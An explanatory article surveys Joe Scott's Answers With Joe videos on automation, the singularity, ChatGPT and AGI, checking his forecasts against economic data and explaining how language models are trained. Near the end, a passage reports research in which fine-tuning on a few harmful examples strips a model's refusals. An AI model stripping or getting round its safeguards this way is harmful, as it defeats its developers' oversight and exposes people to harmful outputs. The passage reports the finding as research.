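# Joe Scott's Answers With Joe videos on superintelligence and AI risk

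## Who Joe Scott is and how he makes his videos

Joe Scott is an American YouTuber who explains science and speculates about the future for a general audience. He studied media arts, then worked as an advertising copywriter while writing films. He started his channel, Answers With Joe, with comic replies to friends' questions, and turned it towards science in 2015 with a video about aliens. He covers subjects as varied as batteries, cults, rockets and Victorian medicine, but has returned to artificial intelligence over several years. His earlier videos on AI deal with automation (the transfer of tasks from people to machines) and the singularity, a supposed future point at which technology, usually through self-improving AI, changes faster than people can predict or follow. The later ones cover chatbots such as ChatGPT and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most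 intellectual tasks at least as well as a person.

The following videos and podcast episodes are wholly or partly about AI. The 2017 and 2021 dates and lengths are for the audio releases, as listed on Winamp under *Conversations With Joe*, a podcast Scott used for years to release the soundtracks of his videos. The last two dates are for the YouTube videos *Where Will Artificial Intelligence (AI) Take Us?* (2023) and *Let's Time Travel To The Year 2100. Here's What To Expect* (2024). The subjects come from Scott's titles, descriptions and chapter lists.

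| Title | Date | Length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Dark Side of the Singularity | 15 May 2017 (audio); again 26 September 2017 | 14:19; 16:18 | What automation and AI threaten |
| How To Survive The Future | 31 May 2017 (audio) | 6:58 | Job losses and how to prepare for them |
| Interview with Isaac Arthur | 20 July 2017 (podcast) | 1:13:30 | The Fermi paradox, cyborgs, AI |
| Ray Kurzweil's Craziest Predictions About The Future | 14 September 2017 (audio) | 15:50 | Kurzweil's forecasts for the next 50 years |
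| Interview with Greg Porter | 12 October 2017 (podcast) | 59:26 | 3D printing, AI and design |
| The Future of War | 6 September 2021 (audio) | 23:30 | Includes drones that AI pilots |
| Will Tesla's FSD Rollout Kill People? | 1 November 2021 (audio) | 22:13 | Self-driving cars, among other viewers' questions |
| Where Will Artificial Intelligence (AI) Take Us? | 29 May 2023 | Over 24 minutes | Chatbots, image generators, threats |
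| Let's Time Travel To The Year 2100 | 8 January 2024 | Over 38 minutes, about four of them on AGI | Predictions for the end of the century |

Each 2017 audio date gives only the latest day on which the video can have appeared. Scott added to the podcast almost every weekday for much of September 2017, far faster than his weekly videos, so he was evidently clearing a backlog. "The Dark Side of the Singularity" came out in May and again, two minutes longer, in that September run. Answers With Joe's *The Dark Side Of The Singularity*, a written version of the video, says Tesla's Model 3 is "going into production this year", which also points to 2017. By 2021 the audio mostly came out on Mondays, the channel's regular day, and probably alongside the videos.

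Two more episodes from September 2017 are related to the subject but not about AI. One covers seven technologies that might keep computers getting faster as Moore's law (the doubling of processing power every two years) comes to an end. The other describes the Matryoshka brain, a hypothetical computer the size of the solar system that would run on the sun's energy.

### From copywriting to science

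Scott graduated in media arts from the University of North Texas in 1998, and according to The North Texan, the university's magazine, he always knew he wanted to write screenplays. He worked as a copywriter at The Dallas Morning News for twelve years, Segev reports in *The Journey to 470,000 YouTube Subscribers*, an article for vidIQ, which sells tools to YouTubers. He wrote a film, *Ocean Front Property*, in 2004, and an undated profile on the podcast-hosting site Podbean says he made it in 2005. He sent it to festivals and later began filming video diaries to promote it.

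He also tried stand-up comedy. He told Colleen Bement of the site Nerd Alert News that both film and comedy were hard to combine with a full-time job. A film needs a lot of money before anyone sees it, and a new comedian waits until one in the morning to perform for other comedians. YouTube let him do a little of each and get feedback quickly, but he still gave it up several times. He finally stuck with it by making a rule to post something every Monday, even if he only said a few words into his phone. The deadline also made him work more efficiently. He set up a small studio in his office, recorded straight to his computer and kept removing things that slowed him down.

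Scott's early videos were pure comedy, and he answered seven or eight questions in each. Segev reports that Scott then noticed real answers drew more response, and cut down to one question per video. A bigger change, which owed much to luck, came in 2015. After about a year of weekly uploads, he took a question about aliens and based his answer on an article he had just read about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of other civilisations in such a large and old universe. He told Bement that when he posted the video, YouTube's recommendation algorithm "smiled on it for some reason". The subscribers it brought in sent similar questions, and he focused on them because he already liked the material. His AI videos grew out of this exchange with his audience, not out of any earlier work on computing.

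That audience was still modest when he took up the singularity, so what he said about AI in 2017 at first reached a small fraction of the people it would reach now. In December 2017 Scott was celebrating five million total views, and Segev dates his 100,000th subscriber to February 2018. A later, undated article in his old university's magazine reported more than half a million subscribers. On 27 April 2025, vidIQ's *Joe Scott YouTube Channel Stats* (2025) listed 2.3 million subscribers, 905 videos and 443.4 million views, with roughly four million views in the previous month.

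Scott has kept less strictly to his Monday schedule as his videos have grown longer. vidIQ lists an average length of 30 minutes and about one upload every two weeks, while the audio versions from 2017 mostly ran between ten and sixteen minutes. In the channel description, Scott still promises a new video every Monday "unless I screw up."

Towards the end of 2021, Scott stopped using the podcast for soundtracks and began using it for long interviews. The last episode on the feed, with the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, dates from May 2023. The *Conversations With Joe* page on Play Podcasts lists 141 episodes over six years, all under comedy.

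### How a video gets made

In the early days, Scott made videos answering whatever his friends on Facebook asked. Once the channel grew, he could pick the most requested subjects, and by the time he spoke to Bement he was getting about twenty suggestions a day through comments, emails and social media. He described choosing among them as "mostly a gut thing". He considers which kinds of video draw views, which he has learned from experience, but he also makes some that he expects few people to watch, because he does not want to end up covering subjects that bore him.

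He also checks whether he has "a particular take" on the subject, since he sees no point in repeating what other people, "usually much smarter than me", have already covered. Having a take matters more for AI than for most of his subjects. A video on the speed of light can succeed by being clear, but there was "no end to the hot takes" on AI in 2023, as Scott wrote in the description of that year's video. He added that the subject had almost broken him.

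A small team now shares the research. Scott gave Bement no typical figure for the hours a video takes, since some "just write themselves" and others come slowly. The transcript he published with a 2017 episode on the Boring Company, Elon Musk's tunnelling venture, is a good example of his writing. He opens by quoting Musk's case for tunnels, then explains that roads clog because people in cities live and work stacked in three dimensions but travel on a flat plane. To the objection that subways have existed for over a century, he replies that they suit New York better than spread-out cities like Dallas, where he would have to drive 20 or 30 minutes to reach the nearest light-rail station. He largely concedes a second objection, that digging is harder than it sounds, listing gas pockets, unstable rock and hidden faults, then jokes that red tape will delay completion until the autumn of "never".

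The piece is fair-minded and easy to follow, but its sources are lopsided. The transcript quotes Musk at length but no tunnelling engineer, and Scott summarises both the objections and the answers himself. For a 2020 episode on a way to generate wind power without moving parts, however, he interviewed the paper's author and also promised listeners "a bit of a reality check".

Jokes and digressions are a regular part of the format. Some videos open with a sketch, and the 2023 AI video has a chapter called "Tangent Cam" that starts less than four minutes in and lasts a minute and a half. Both of the later AI videos also include a sponsor's offer. In the 2023 one, Scott directs viewers to a companion video on Nebula, a subscription streaming service, where he tries out the AI apps himself, which is the closest he comes to first-hand testing.

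### What the method means for AI

Scott is a generalist who does no AI research of his own. He reads what specialists and journalists have published, decides what he finds convincing and explains it. In astronomy and spaceflight he often talks to experts directly, and his podcast includes long conversations with the Oxford astrophysicist Becky Smethurst and with Peter Beck, who runs the launch company Rocket Lab. The podcast covers AI less thoroughly. Only three guests have episode descriptions that mention it, and none is an AI researcher: Isaac Arthur, a fellow YouTuber; Greg Porter, an architect who builds his own fabrication machines; and James Mault, a surgeon who founded medical device companies.

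His AI videos are therefore about as reliable as the forecasts and news reports he draws on, with some loss of precision. In the spring of 2017 he used the same figure twice, first as a firm prediction and then as a possibility. The written version of "The Dark Side of the Singularity" cites a BBC report for the finding that 30% of jobs "are going to go away" within ten years. In the description of "How To Survive The Future", released about two weeks after the first audio version, economists warn that 30% of jobs "could go away". Neither version names the study behind the number.

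If Scott chooses subjects partly by how many views he expects, he will tend to cover AI when it is in the news or when someone has made a startling forecast, and titles containing "Dark Side" and "Craziest Predictions" fit that pattern. Such titles don't show that the videos themselves exaggerate. Scott is fairly open about where reporting stops and opinion begins. He labelled a 2021 piece on space travel an editorial, told viewers that the opinions were his "as of this recording anyway" and invited disagreement, and he ended his description of a video on thorium reactors with "You be the judge." His accounts of AI forecasts show what an attentive layman took the experts to be predicting at the time, but a forecast is no likelier to be true because he repeats it. His own opinions should be judged by the reasons he gives for them.

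### The terms

Popular writing about AI's future usually sorts systems into three levels, and Scott includes a chapter called "Three Levels of AI" in the 2023 video. The blog Wait But Why (2015) describes the usual version. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as playing chess or planning a driving route. AGI matches a person at all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is far beyond any human in practically everything. A system that does most intellectual work as well as a person but fails at some of it counts as AGI under the looser definition in common use, but not under the blog's stricter one.

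The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic account of the step from the second level to the third in a 1965 paper. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beats people at every such task would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones again, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion"; Wolfram (2016), in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, recalls meeting Good and believes he coined the phrase. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, gave the idea its other name, the technological singularity, in a 1993 essay where he argued that people could not foresee events beyond the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) did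 much the same for the third level and for the worry that people might be unable to control a machine that had reached it.

These writers do not all mean the same thing, and Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, complains about that. He also doubts that superintelligence is a sound idea, because he thinks equivalent intelligence already exists in a great many systems. Fortune's 2017 profile of Kurzweil defines the singularity as the point at which computers surpass human intelligence. Machines could in principle reach that point without setting off the runaway change that Good and Vinge had in mind. Scott used the term even more loosely in 2017. The "dark side" in his title is mostly the loss of jobs to automation, and a self-driving lorry can put its driver out of work without being more intelligent than the driver at anything else.

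## His videos on the singularity before ChatGPT

Scott opens "The Dark Side of the Singularity" with horses. In the written version from Answers With Joe, he says people relied on them for transport for thousands of years, "and in 13 years, that all changed." He thinks automation and AI will cause a far bigger upheaval, which will make the switch from horses to cars look "like switching from Coke to ...". In the video's subtitle, "How To Not Be A Horse", the horse stands for a worker.

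He first grants the benefits, expecting "an era of amazing productivity and innovation" in the description and admitting that the singularity is a lot of fun to talk about. But he argues that employers in hundreds of industries will prefer a machine to a person, because it can work around the clock, at twice the speed, without mistakes or wages. Factories that had already lost jobs to outsourcing are losing more to automation. Coal miners, who were prominent in the 2016 election, are the best-known example of workers losing jobs this way.

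Scott turns next to drivers, who take up much of the written version. He mentions Tesla's Model 3, a Nissan prototype he had seen on the YouTube show Fully Charged, Cadillac's laser-scanned map of American highways, and work at Google, Apple and Ford. Uber has an obvious motive, since it could stop paying its drivers. The only futurist Scott names is Peter Diamandis, who predicted that owning a car would be an outdated idea in ten years. Diamandis co-founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, so he was not a neutral source. Scott concludes that automation is coming whether people like it or not, and asks whether they will be able to change with it.

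Several of his figures are wrong. His prediction that 30% of jobs would disappear almost certainly comes from an estimate by the consultancy PwC, which the BBC reported in March 2017. PwC had written that up to 30% of British jobs could be at high risk of automation by the early 2030s, and it expected new jobs to offset at least some of the losses. Scott turned the risk into a certainty, shortened the period to ten years and left out the country. Estimates like this often lost their caveats as people repeated them. In GoTranscript's *Exploring the Future of Employment*, Carl Frey of Oxford University discusses the best known of them, his 2013 estimate with Michael Osborne that machines could take over 47% of American jobs. They were estimating what would become technically possible, not how many people would be out of work.

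Scott's claim that transport accounts for a quarter of American jobs is further off. The US Bureau of Transportation Statistics put transport and related industries at about 9% of employment in 2017, and many of those workers build, sell or repair vehicles rather than drive them. He also says Uber "made over 2 billion dollars" in 2016, but it lost about $2.8 billion that year. These mistakes make the danger look nearer and larger than it was. His argument does not depend on them, however, because it assumes only that machines will take over a great deal of paid work. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but Diamandis's ten years are almost up, and about nine in ten American households still own a car.

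The video has "How To" in its subtitle, but the written version contains very little advice. Scott calls a basic income, a flat payment to everyone, "an interesting idea" and notes that some places are testing it. (Finland had begun paying 2,000 unemployed people 560 euros a month that January.) The text is only about 600 words, perhaps four minutes of speech, and the longer recording lasts 16 minutes, so he may well have said more on camera.

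He followed it with *How to Survive the Future*, a seven-minute video on how to prepare. In the description, he promises "what I think are the best options" without listing them, and warns of unemployment worse than in the Great Depression. American unemployment peaked at about 25% in 1933. Losing 30% of jobs would push it above that level only if hardly any of the displaced workers found other work. Scott's preferred advice may have been to start a business. That September he interviewed Jason Croft, an advocate of entrepreneurship, about using new technology "instead of being steamrolled" by it, as he put it in the episode description on Winamp.

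### Exponential growth and Kurzweil's dates

The idea of a "singularity" in Scott's title rests on an argument about exponential growth, which he mentions but does not explain in the written version. Kurzweil, its best-known advocate, predicts in *So what is the singularity?* (2005) that machines will match "the range and subtlety of human intelligence" within a quarter of a century and then far surpass it. He usually dates the match to 2029 and the singularity to 2045. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, he says that people will be able to multiply their intelligence "many millions fold" by 2045.

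Such numbers come from repeated doubling. If computing power starts at 1 in 2005 and doubles every two years, it reaches 64 by 2017, 4,096 by 2029 and just over a million by 2045. Someone in 2017 who expected the next twelve years to bring the same gain of 63 as the previous twelve would predict 127 for 2029, about a thirtieth of the true figure. Kurzweil thinks most people forecast in this straight-line way, so the future keeps surprising them.

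The arithmetic is correct, but it does not produce a singularity. A quantity that doubles every two years is finite on every date, and it doubles between 2043 and 2045 just as it did between 2005 and 2007. For it to become infinite in a finite time, the doublings have to speed up. If the first took two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, infinitely many would fit into four years. I. J. Good's self-improving machines might behave like this for a while, but the past growth of computer chips cannot show that they would, and doubling a computer's power does not make it think twice as well.

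Physical limits are another problem. In *When will the technological singularity occur?*, Baird (2013), a physicist, calls the idea "wishful thinking" and says it will never happen. The objection is hard to answer if the singularity means that technology becomes "essentially infinite", which is the version Baird attacks. It has less force against the weaker claim that machines will surpass people and change the world faster than anyone can follow, because growth would only have to continue long enough for that to happen.

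Scott knew that the doubling might stop. His 2017 video on Moore's law starts from the fact that it was already slowing, which he blames on heat and quantum tunnelling, the tendency of electrons to leak through very thin barriers. He then discusses possible replacements for ordinary silicon chips, including graphene, light-based transistors and computers made of DNA. Kurzweil similarly argues that whenever one technology reaches its limits, another takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. That has happened several times, but nothing guarantees that a successor will be ready.

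Scott was less cautious about Kurzweil's record. He introduces the podcast episode "Ray Kurzweil's Craziest Predictions About The Future" by saying that the predictions "have an 86% success rate." Kurzweil calculated that rate himself in 2010, when he graded 147 of his forecasts for 2009 and marked 127 as correct or essentially correct. A stricter grader might have reached a very different total, because most of his predictions have "so many loopholes that they border on the unfalsifiable," according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*.

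Even a fair score on laptops and speech recognition would be weak evidence about Kurzweil's stranger forecasts. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he believes that anyone alive in 2029 will still be alive in 2529, and that he can bring back his dead father. His date for human-level AI has held up much better. It was among the earliest expert predictions when he proposed it, and many researchers now expect AGI at about that time or sooner.

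### Workers as horses

Others made the horse comparison before Scott. Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote in the early 1980s that human labour would lose its importance, as horses had when farmers got tractors. The economic historian Gregory Clark took up the idea in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). It reached a mass audience when the YouTuber CGP Grey released the 15-minute video *Humans Need Not Apply* on 13 August 2014. According to Wikipedia, Grey later renamed the video "Humans are Becoming Horses".

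A post on the blog kottke.org, *Humans need not apply*, reduces Grey's argument to two premises, that technology improves faster than biology can and that economics always wins. Grey points out that there is little work a horse can do that pays for its housing and hay, even though horses did not become lazy, and expects many capable people to become unemployable "through no fault of their own." Scott's subtitle is close enough to suggest that he knew the video, but he credits neither Grey nor Leontief in the written version.

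His figure of 13 years probably comes from two photographs of Fifth Avenue in New York that futurists like to show, one from 1900 with the street full of carriages and one from 1913 with it full of cars. The country as a whole changed far more slowly. The United States had about 21 million horses and mules in 1900, some 26 million around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. So the number was still rising when Scott's 13 years ended, and the collapse then took more than four decades. A trade that shrinks over 45 years can do so largely through retirement, but one that vanishes in 13 puts people out of work in mid-career.

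Clark explains more exactly than Scott why horses lost their jobs. Horses could always have kept working at some wage, but that wage was too low to pay for their feed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a day's haulage by horse sells for $3 and the horse costs $1 a day to keep. Then a lorry begins doing the same work for 60 cents. Nobody will now pay more than 60 cents for the horse's day, so its owner loses 40 cents every day and does not replace it when it dies. The lorry only has to be cheaper at the work that had been paying for the horse, even if the horse is still better at other things.

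### Replies to the comparison

Machines have been taking over human work for centuries without leaving most people idle. Weber (2021) observes in *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs*, an article for the Computer History Museum, that machines took over most tasks long ago and that people hardly notice any more. A modern breakfast, for example, depends on semi-autonomous combine harvesters and automated factories.

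The economist David Autor explains in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) how employment can survive automation. Most jobs combine several tasks, and when a machine takes over some of them, the rest can become more valuable. Between 1980 and 2010, American banks installed hundreds of thousands of cash machines, yet the number of bank tellers rose from about 500,000 to 550,000. Each branch needed fewer tellers, so branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. Tellers spent less time counting money and more dealing with customers.

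Unlike horses, people can also move into work that did not exist before. *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, explains the demand for labour by comparing the tasks that machines take over with the new tasks in which people have the advantage. In the United States, the two effects roughly balanced for four decades after 1947. In the three decades after 1987, automation displaced workers faster and new tasks appeared more slowly. These findings give Scott's worry some support, but they also show that the outcome varies with the kind of technology companies develop.

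But new tasks protect workers only as long as people do them better or more cheaply than machines. If a machine can do every task, it can do the new ones too. Economists then appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain from trading even with someone who is worse at everything. For example, a machine might be able to write 100 legal briefs or make 10 home visits to the sick in a day, while a person can do only one of either. While machines are scarce and a brief sells for $10, a machine earns $1,000 a day by writing. Switching it to home visits would be worthwhile only if each visit paid at least $100, so a person can charge almost that much for one.

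If machines become so plentiful that anyone can rent one for $50 a day, ten visits cost $5 each, and a person who makes one visit a day can earn no more than $5. Comparative advantage still means that the person has something to sell, but the income may not cover food. These figures are also invented, but the same conclusion holds whenever machines can do all the work and are cheap enough to build and run. People are then in the position of Clark's horses, unless they have income other than wages or customers insist on a human being. Unlike horses, people can own shares in the machines and vote for something like the basic income that Scott mentions.

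### What has happened to jobs since 2017

Scott's ten years end in the spring of 2027, and American workers have so far avoided the fate he described. Unemployment in November 2026 was slightly lower than when he made the video, at 4.0% according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). But hiring had stalled. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026 that companies attributed to AI, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). American employers lay off more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month, so the total for those three and a half years is smaller than the number of layoffs in a normal week.

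Layoff counts don't include people whom companies never hire. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The decline is an early sign of trouble in particular jobs, but it is far from affecting 30% of all jobs.

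The forecast that Scott repeated will therefore almost certainly fail. The horse comparison is harder to test, because new machines also increased the demand for horses for a long time. Railways needed horses to carry goods to and from the station, and the number of horses fell only when engines could do that work too. The writer Calum Chace was still discussing "peak horse" and the automation of mental work in 2025, in Future of Life Institute's *From Peak Horse to Peak Human*. Healthy employment in 2026 shows that AI cannot yet replace most workers at a lower cost, but it cannot show whether future machines will.

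### Drones, doom and the fear of extinction

Scott's other videos from these years touch on AI in different ways. The most extravagant is "The Matryoshka Brain", about a computer the size of the solar system. Robert Bradbury proposed the design in 1997, and Boing Boing's *A computer the size of a star would nest Dyson spheres* explains how it would work. Engineers would enclose a star in a shell of computers powered by its light, then build a larger shell around the first to run on its waste heat, and so on until the outermost shell was almost as cold as the space around it. Scott says the computer could simulate entire universes. He describes it as a marvel and doesn't suggest that it might be dangerous.

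By the autumn of 2021, he was treating AI as a more practical matter. In "The Future of War" he discussed AI-piloted drones, cyberwarfare and fighting in space, and called the prospect "weird. And terrifying." Two months later he asked whether Tesla's self-driving software would kill people. In 2017 he had said that self-driving cars were "pretty much here" and worried about drivers' jobs.

The title of Scott's August 2021 video, "This Video Will Doom You", would suit a video about Roko's basilisk. *Roko's basilisk* describes the basilisk as a 2010 thought experiment by Roko, a user of the internet forum Less Wrong. Roko argued that a powerful future AI would have a reason to torture anyone who had imagined it but not helped to build it, so merely hearing the argument might put a person in danger. Most commenters rejected the argument, objecting that the AI would gain nothing by carrying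 out the threat. In his video description, Scott promises only paradoxes and thought experiments, without naming any, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

Losing work to AI and dying because of it are separate dangers, because a superintelligence could in principle kill everyone while unemployment was low. After saying in "The Dark Side" that people's response to automation will alter "our future as a species", which sounds like a warning about extinction, Scott discusses only jobs and income. He could easily have raised the larger fear. In the month when he released the longer audio version, Fortune contrasted Elon Musk, who feared that competition over AI would cause a third world war, with Mark Zuckerberg, who called such talk "irresponsible". Scott does not mention extinction in the description of any of his AI videos or interviews before 2022, though he may have discussed it in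 his conversation with Isaac Arthur. The closest he comes is in "The Future of War", where the danger is that people will use AI to kill each other.

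## His videos on ChatGPT, general AI and AI risk since 2023

Scott's first video about ChatGPT, "Where Will Artificial Intelligence (AI) Take Us?", came out on 29 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022. In the description, Scott wrote that there was by then "some new groundbreaking revelation every other day", and that chatbots and image generators had "irrevocably changed" the landscape, especially for people who create content. The description and chapter titles show the topics he covered and their order, but little about his conclusions.

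He calls the opening chapter "AI's Second-Tower Moment", presumably after 11 September 2001, when many people thought the first plane was an accident and realised it was an attack only when the second hit. The two planes may correspond to ChatGPT and GPT-4, the stronger model that OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. ChatGPT alone might have been a novelty, but a much better model fifteen weeks later suggested that the progress would continue. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in about the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor had scored in the bottom tenth. Eric Martínez argued in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024) that OpenAI's comparison group included many people retaking the exam, and that a fairer comparison put GPT-4 below the 69th percentile, though that was still a large improvement for a single new model.

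One viewer of the digression that follows, "Tangent Cam", thanked Scott for talking honestly about doubting the worth of his own work. AI threatened both of his old trades, copywriting and screenwriting. YouTube had freed him from having to raise money for films, and the new AI generators offered everyone else the same freedom. Hollywood's screenwriters had been on strike since 2 May, partly over AI. The agreement that ended the strike in September bars studios from crediting AI as a writer or making writers use it.

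### The three levels

Scott then spends four and a half minutes on the three levels of AI. ChatGPT was hard to place among them because it could write a poem, a sales letter or a working program, which no narrow system can, yet it made mistakes in simple arithmetic. *Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, addresses this by rating breadth and skill separately. On its scale, the chess program Stockfish is superhuman but narrow, while ChatGPT is general but only "emerging", meaning roughly as good as an unskilled person or a little better.

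Some people reject the term AI. One of Scott's viewers insisted that there is no real AI because the programs do not think. Even Willison (2023), a software developer who is enthusiastic about the technology, tries to avoid talking about "AI", and *Talking Large Language Models with Rooftop Ruby* lists his reasons among the topics of a podcast. Four months after Scott's video, Willison had to tidy up the podcast transcript himself because he could not get a good edit from either Claude or GPT-4, although editing a transcript is routine office work.

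Progress since then has been fast but uneven, and a scale with three levels describes it badly. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, proposed measuring a model by how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks it completes half the time. The figure was about five minutes for GPT-4 and about an hour for the best model of early 2025. By late 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. No model Scott could have tried in May 2023 came close. But most of the tasks in such tests involve software, and AGI would also have to manage most other intellectual work.

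### Pictures, clients and creative work

Scott names Midjourney and DALL-E as examples of generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request. Most image generators of the time used a process called diffusion. Engineers add random noise to many captioned pictures and train a network to estimate the added noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, using the words of the request to guide each step.

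In the description he also links to *Did We Just Change Animation Forever?*, a February 2023 video in which the studio Corridor Digital explains how it made a cartoon without drawing it. The team filmed actors in front of a green screen, then used the image generator Stable Diffusion to redraw each frame in the style of Japanese animation. They trained the program on stills from an existing film so it could reproduce that style, and many animators objected that the studio was taking advantage of other artists' work.

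Two viewers quote a joke that clients will have to describe accurately what they want before they can replace creative workers with AI, so "We're safe." Scott may have repeated it in the video, but he probably did not write it, because programmers had long told the same joke about themselves. It also makes the doubtful assumption that clients need an accurate description to get what they want. One viewer who liked the joke describes a fiancé, a graphic designer, whose colleagues could say what they wanted only after seeing what they did not want, so he began making three versions of everything for them to choose from. An image generator can make thirty versions in a few minutes, so it suits a client who cannot write a brief.

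Data on freelance jobs do not support the joke either. In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, postings for writing and coding jobs on a large freelancing website had fallen by 21% compared with postings for work that depends more on manual skills. Image generators similarly reduced postings for graphic design and 3D modelling by 17%. Those who keep their work may still benefit. A designer who had used Photoshop for 25 years told Scott that AI did the "grunt" work very well and left more time for the rest, but an artist with 35 years' experience wrote to him of feeling "obsolete, old and scared".

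### How a language model works

The longest of these chapters, at nearly seven minutes, explains large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. An LLM is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text. (Strictly, it predicts the next token, which can be a whole word or part of one.)

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Tanzania is". The network gives a score to every word in its vocabulary. If the only candidates were Dar es Salaam, Dodoma and Nairobi, their scores might be 2, 1 and −1 (these numbers are invented). To turn the scores into probabilities, the program raises the constant *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37. It then divides each result by their total, 10.48, which gives Dar es Salaam a probability of 70.5%, Dodoma 26% and Nairobi 3.5%. The program picks one at random according to these probabilities,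 adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next word.

During training, the text supplies the right answer. If the next word is Dodoma, the network's penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that word, here 1.35. An algorithm then calculates how much each of the network's billions of internal numbers contributed to the penalty, and changes them all slightly to reduce it. When the probability of Dodoma reaches 50%, the penalty is down to 0.69. Over a trillion words or more, the network learns whatever improves its predictions, including rules of grammar and the names of capitals, without anyone entering them by hand.

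The phrase "next-word prediction" makes this sound cruder than it is. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the example of a detective novel that ends with the words "the murderer is". To predict the name, a reader needs to have followed the plot, and presumably a machine does too. Whether that counts as thinking depends partly on how the word is defined, but a program can do a person's job either way.

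Prediction also explains some typical mistakes. A viewer from New Zealand asked ChatGPT for a story in the local idiom. The story had jandals, a dairy and a pushbike, but it used American spelling, which dominates the internet. Another viewer mentioned a lawyer who had filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The case, *Mata v. Avianca*, was in the news that weekend. ChatGPT had produced six plausible decisions because it had learned what case names and citations look like, and its training didn't require it to check that the cases existed. The judge later fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

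A network that only predicts text is also a poor assistant. Given a question, it may write five more questions, because lists of questions are common online. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI describe the remedy in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). They first paid people to write good answers to thousands of requests and trained the model to imitate them. Then people ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second network learned to predict those rankings. Finally, the researchers adjusted the model to produce answers that the second network would rate highly. People preferred the answers of a small model tuned this way to those of an untuned model more than a hundred times its size. Because the method rewards answers that people like, it can also reward answers that are confident but wrong.

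### Alpaca

Scott discusses Alpaca for the next two minutes. Researchers at Stanford University announced this chatbot on 13 March 2023, the day before GPT-4 came out. They started with the smallest of Meta's LLaMA models, which has seven billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They gave 175 examples written by people to text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's models, and had it generate 52,000 more. OpenAI charged them less than $500 for this. Tuning LLaMA on the results took three hours on eight processors and would have cost less than $100 on most rented computers. In a small blind test, the Stanford researchers preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

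The famous price of under $600 left out the most expensive part, training the underlying model. That had taken Meta about 82,000 processor-hours, whereas the tuning took 24. The even score in the blind test was misleading too. Four days before Scott's video, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues published *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They had tuned models on ChatGPT's output, and people rated the imitations highly at first. More exacting tests showed that the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style but little of its knowledge. Alpaca itself named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, decades after the government had decided to move the capital to Dodoma.

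Later work got better results from the method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned several small open models on about 800,000 examples from its large reasoning model, R1. One with only seven billion parameters, the same size as Alpaca, solved 55% of the problems on a hard American mathematics competition, against 9% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. DeepSeek started with better base models, and its examples spelled out the reasoning, so a model cheaply trained to copy a larger one can perform very well when the base model and examples are good.

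Alpaca illustrated two difficulties in controlling the spread of AI. Customers who buy access to a company's model can use its outputs to train a rival, and the company's terms of use may be all that forbids it. And no one can recall a model once its parameters are public. Meta had given LLaMA only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone posted it on the forum 4chan. Stanford took down its demonstration of Alpaca soon after launch, citing the cost and weak content filters. By then it had published the examples and the training code, and hobbyists were running similar models on their own laptops.

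Tuning can remove a model's safeguards as cheaply as it can make the model polite. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, made it comply with requests it would normally refuse. OpenAI can monitor its customers and close their accounts, but nobody can do that with a copy of a model on a private computer. Scott's word "irrevocably" describes the release of such copies better than it describes changes in the market for online video.

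After discussing Alpaca, Scott spends almost three minutes on his companion video for Nebula, "Testing AI So You Don't Have To". An amateur's test is useful to other amateurs, but its results depend as much on the tester as on the program. Scott's viewers disagreed even about ChatGPT's computer code, which is easy to check. One said an old teacher had used ChatGPT to program a classroom robot, which worked after some careful prompting. A professional coder found its code "usually buggy" and preferred to use ChatGPT for brainstorming.

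### Threats now and later

The chapter "Immediate Threats" begins 24 minutes in. The title implies that other threats are further off, but Scott names neither kind in the summary at the top of his description and puts no probability on any of them. He did give the subject some menace on screen. One viewer admired how the room darkened whenever he discussed what might go wrong.

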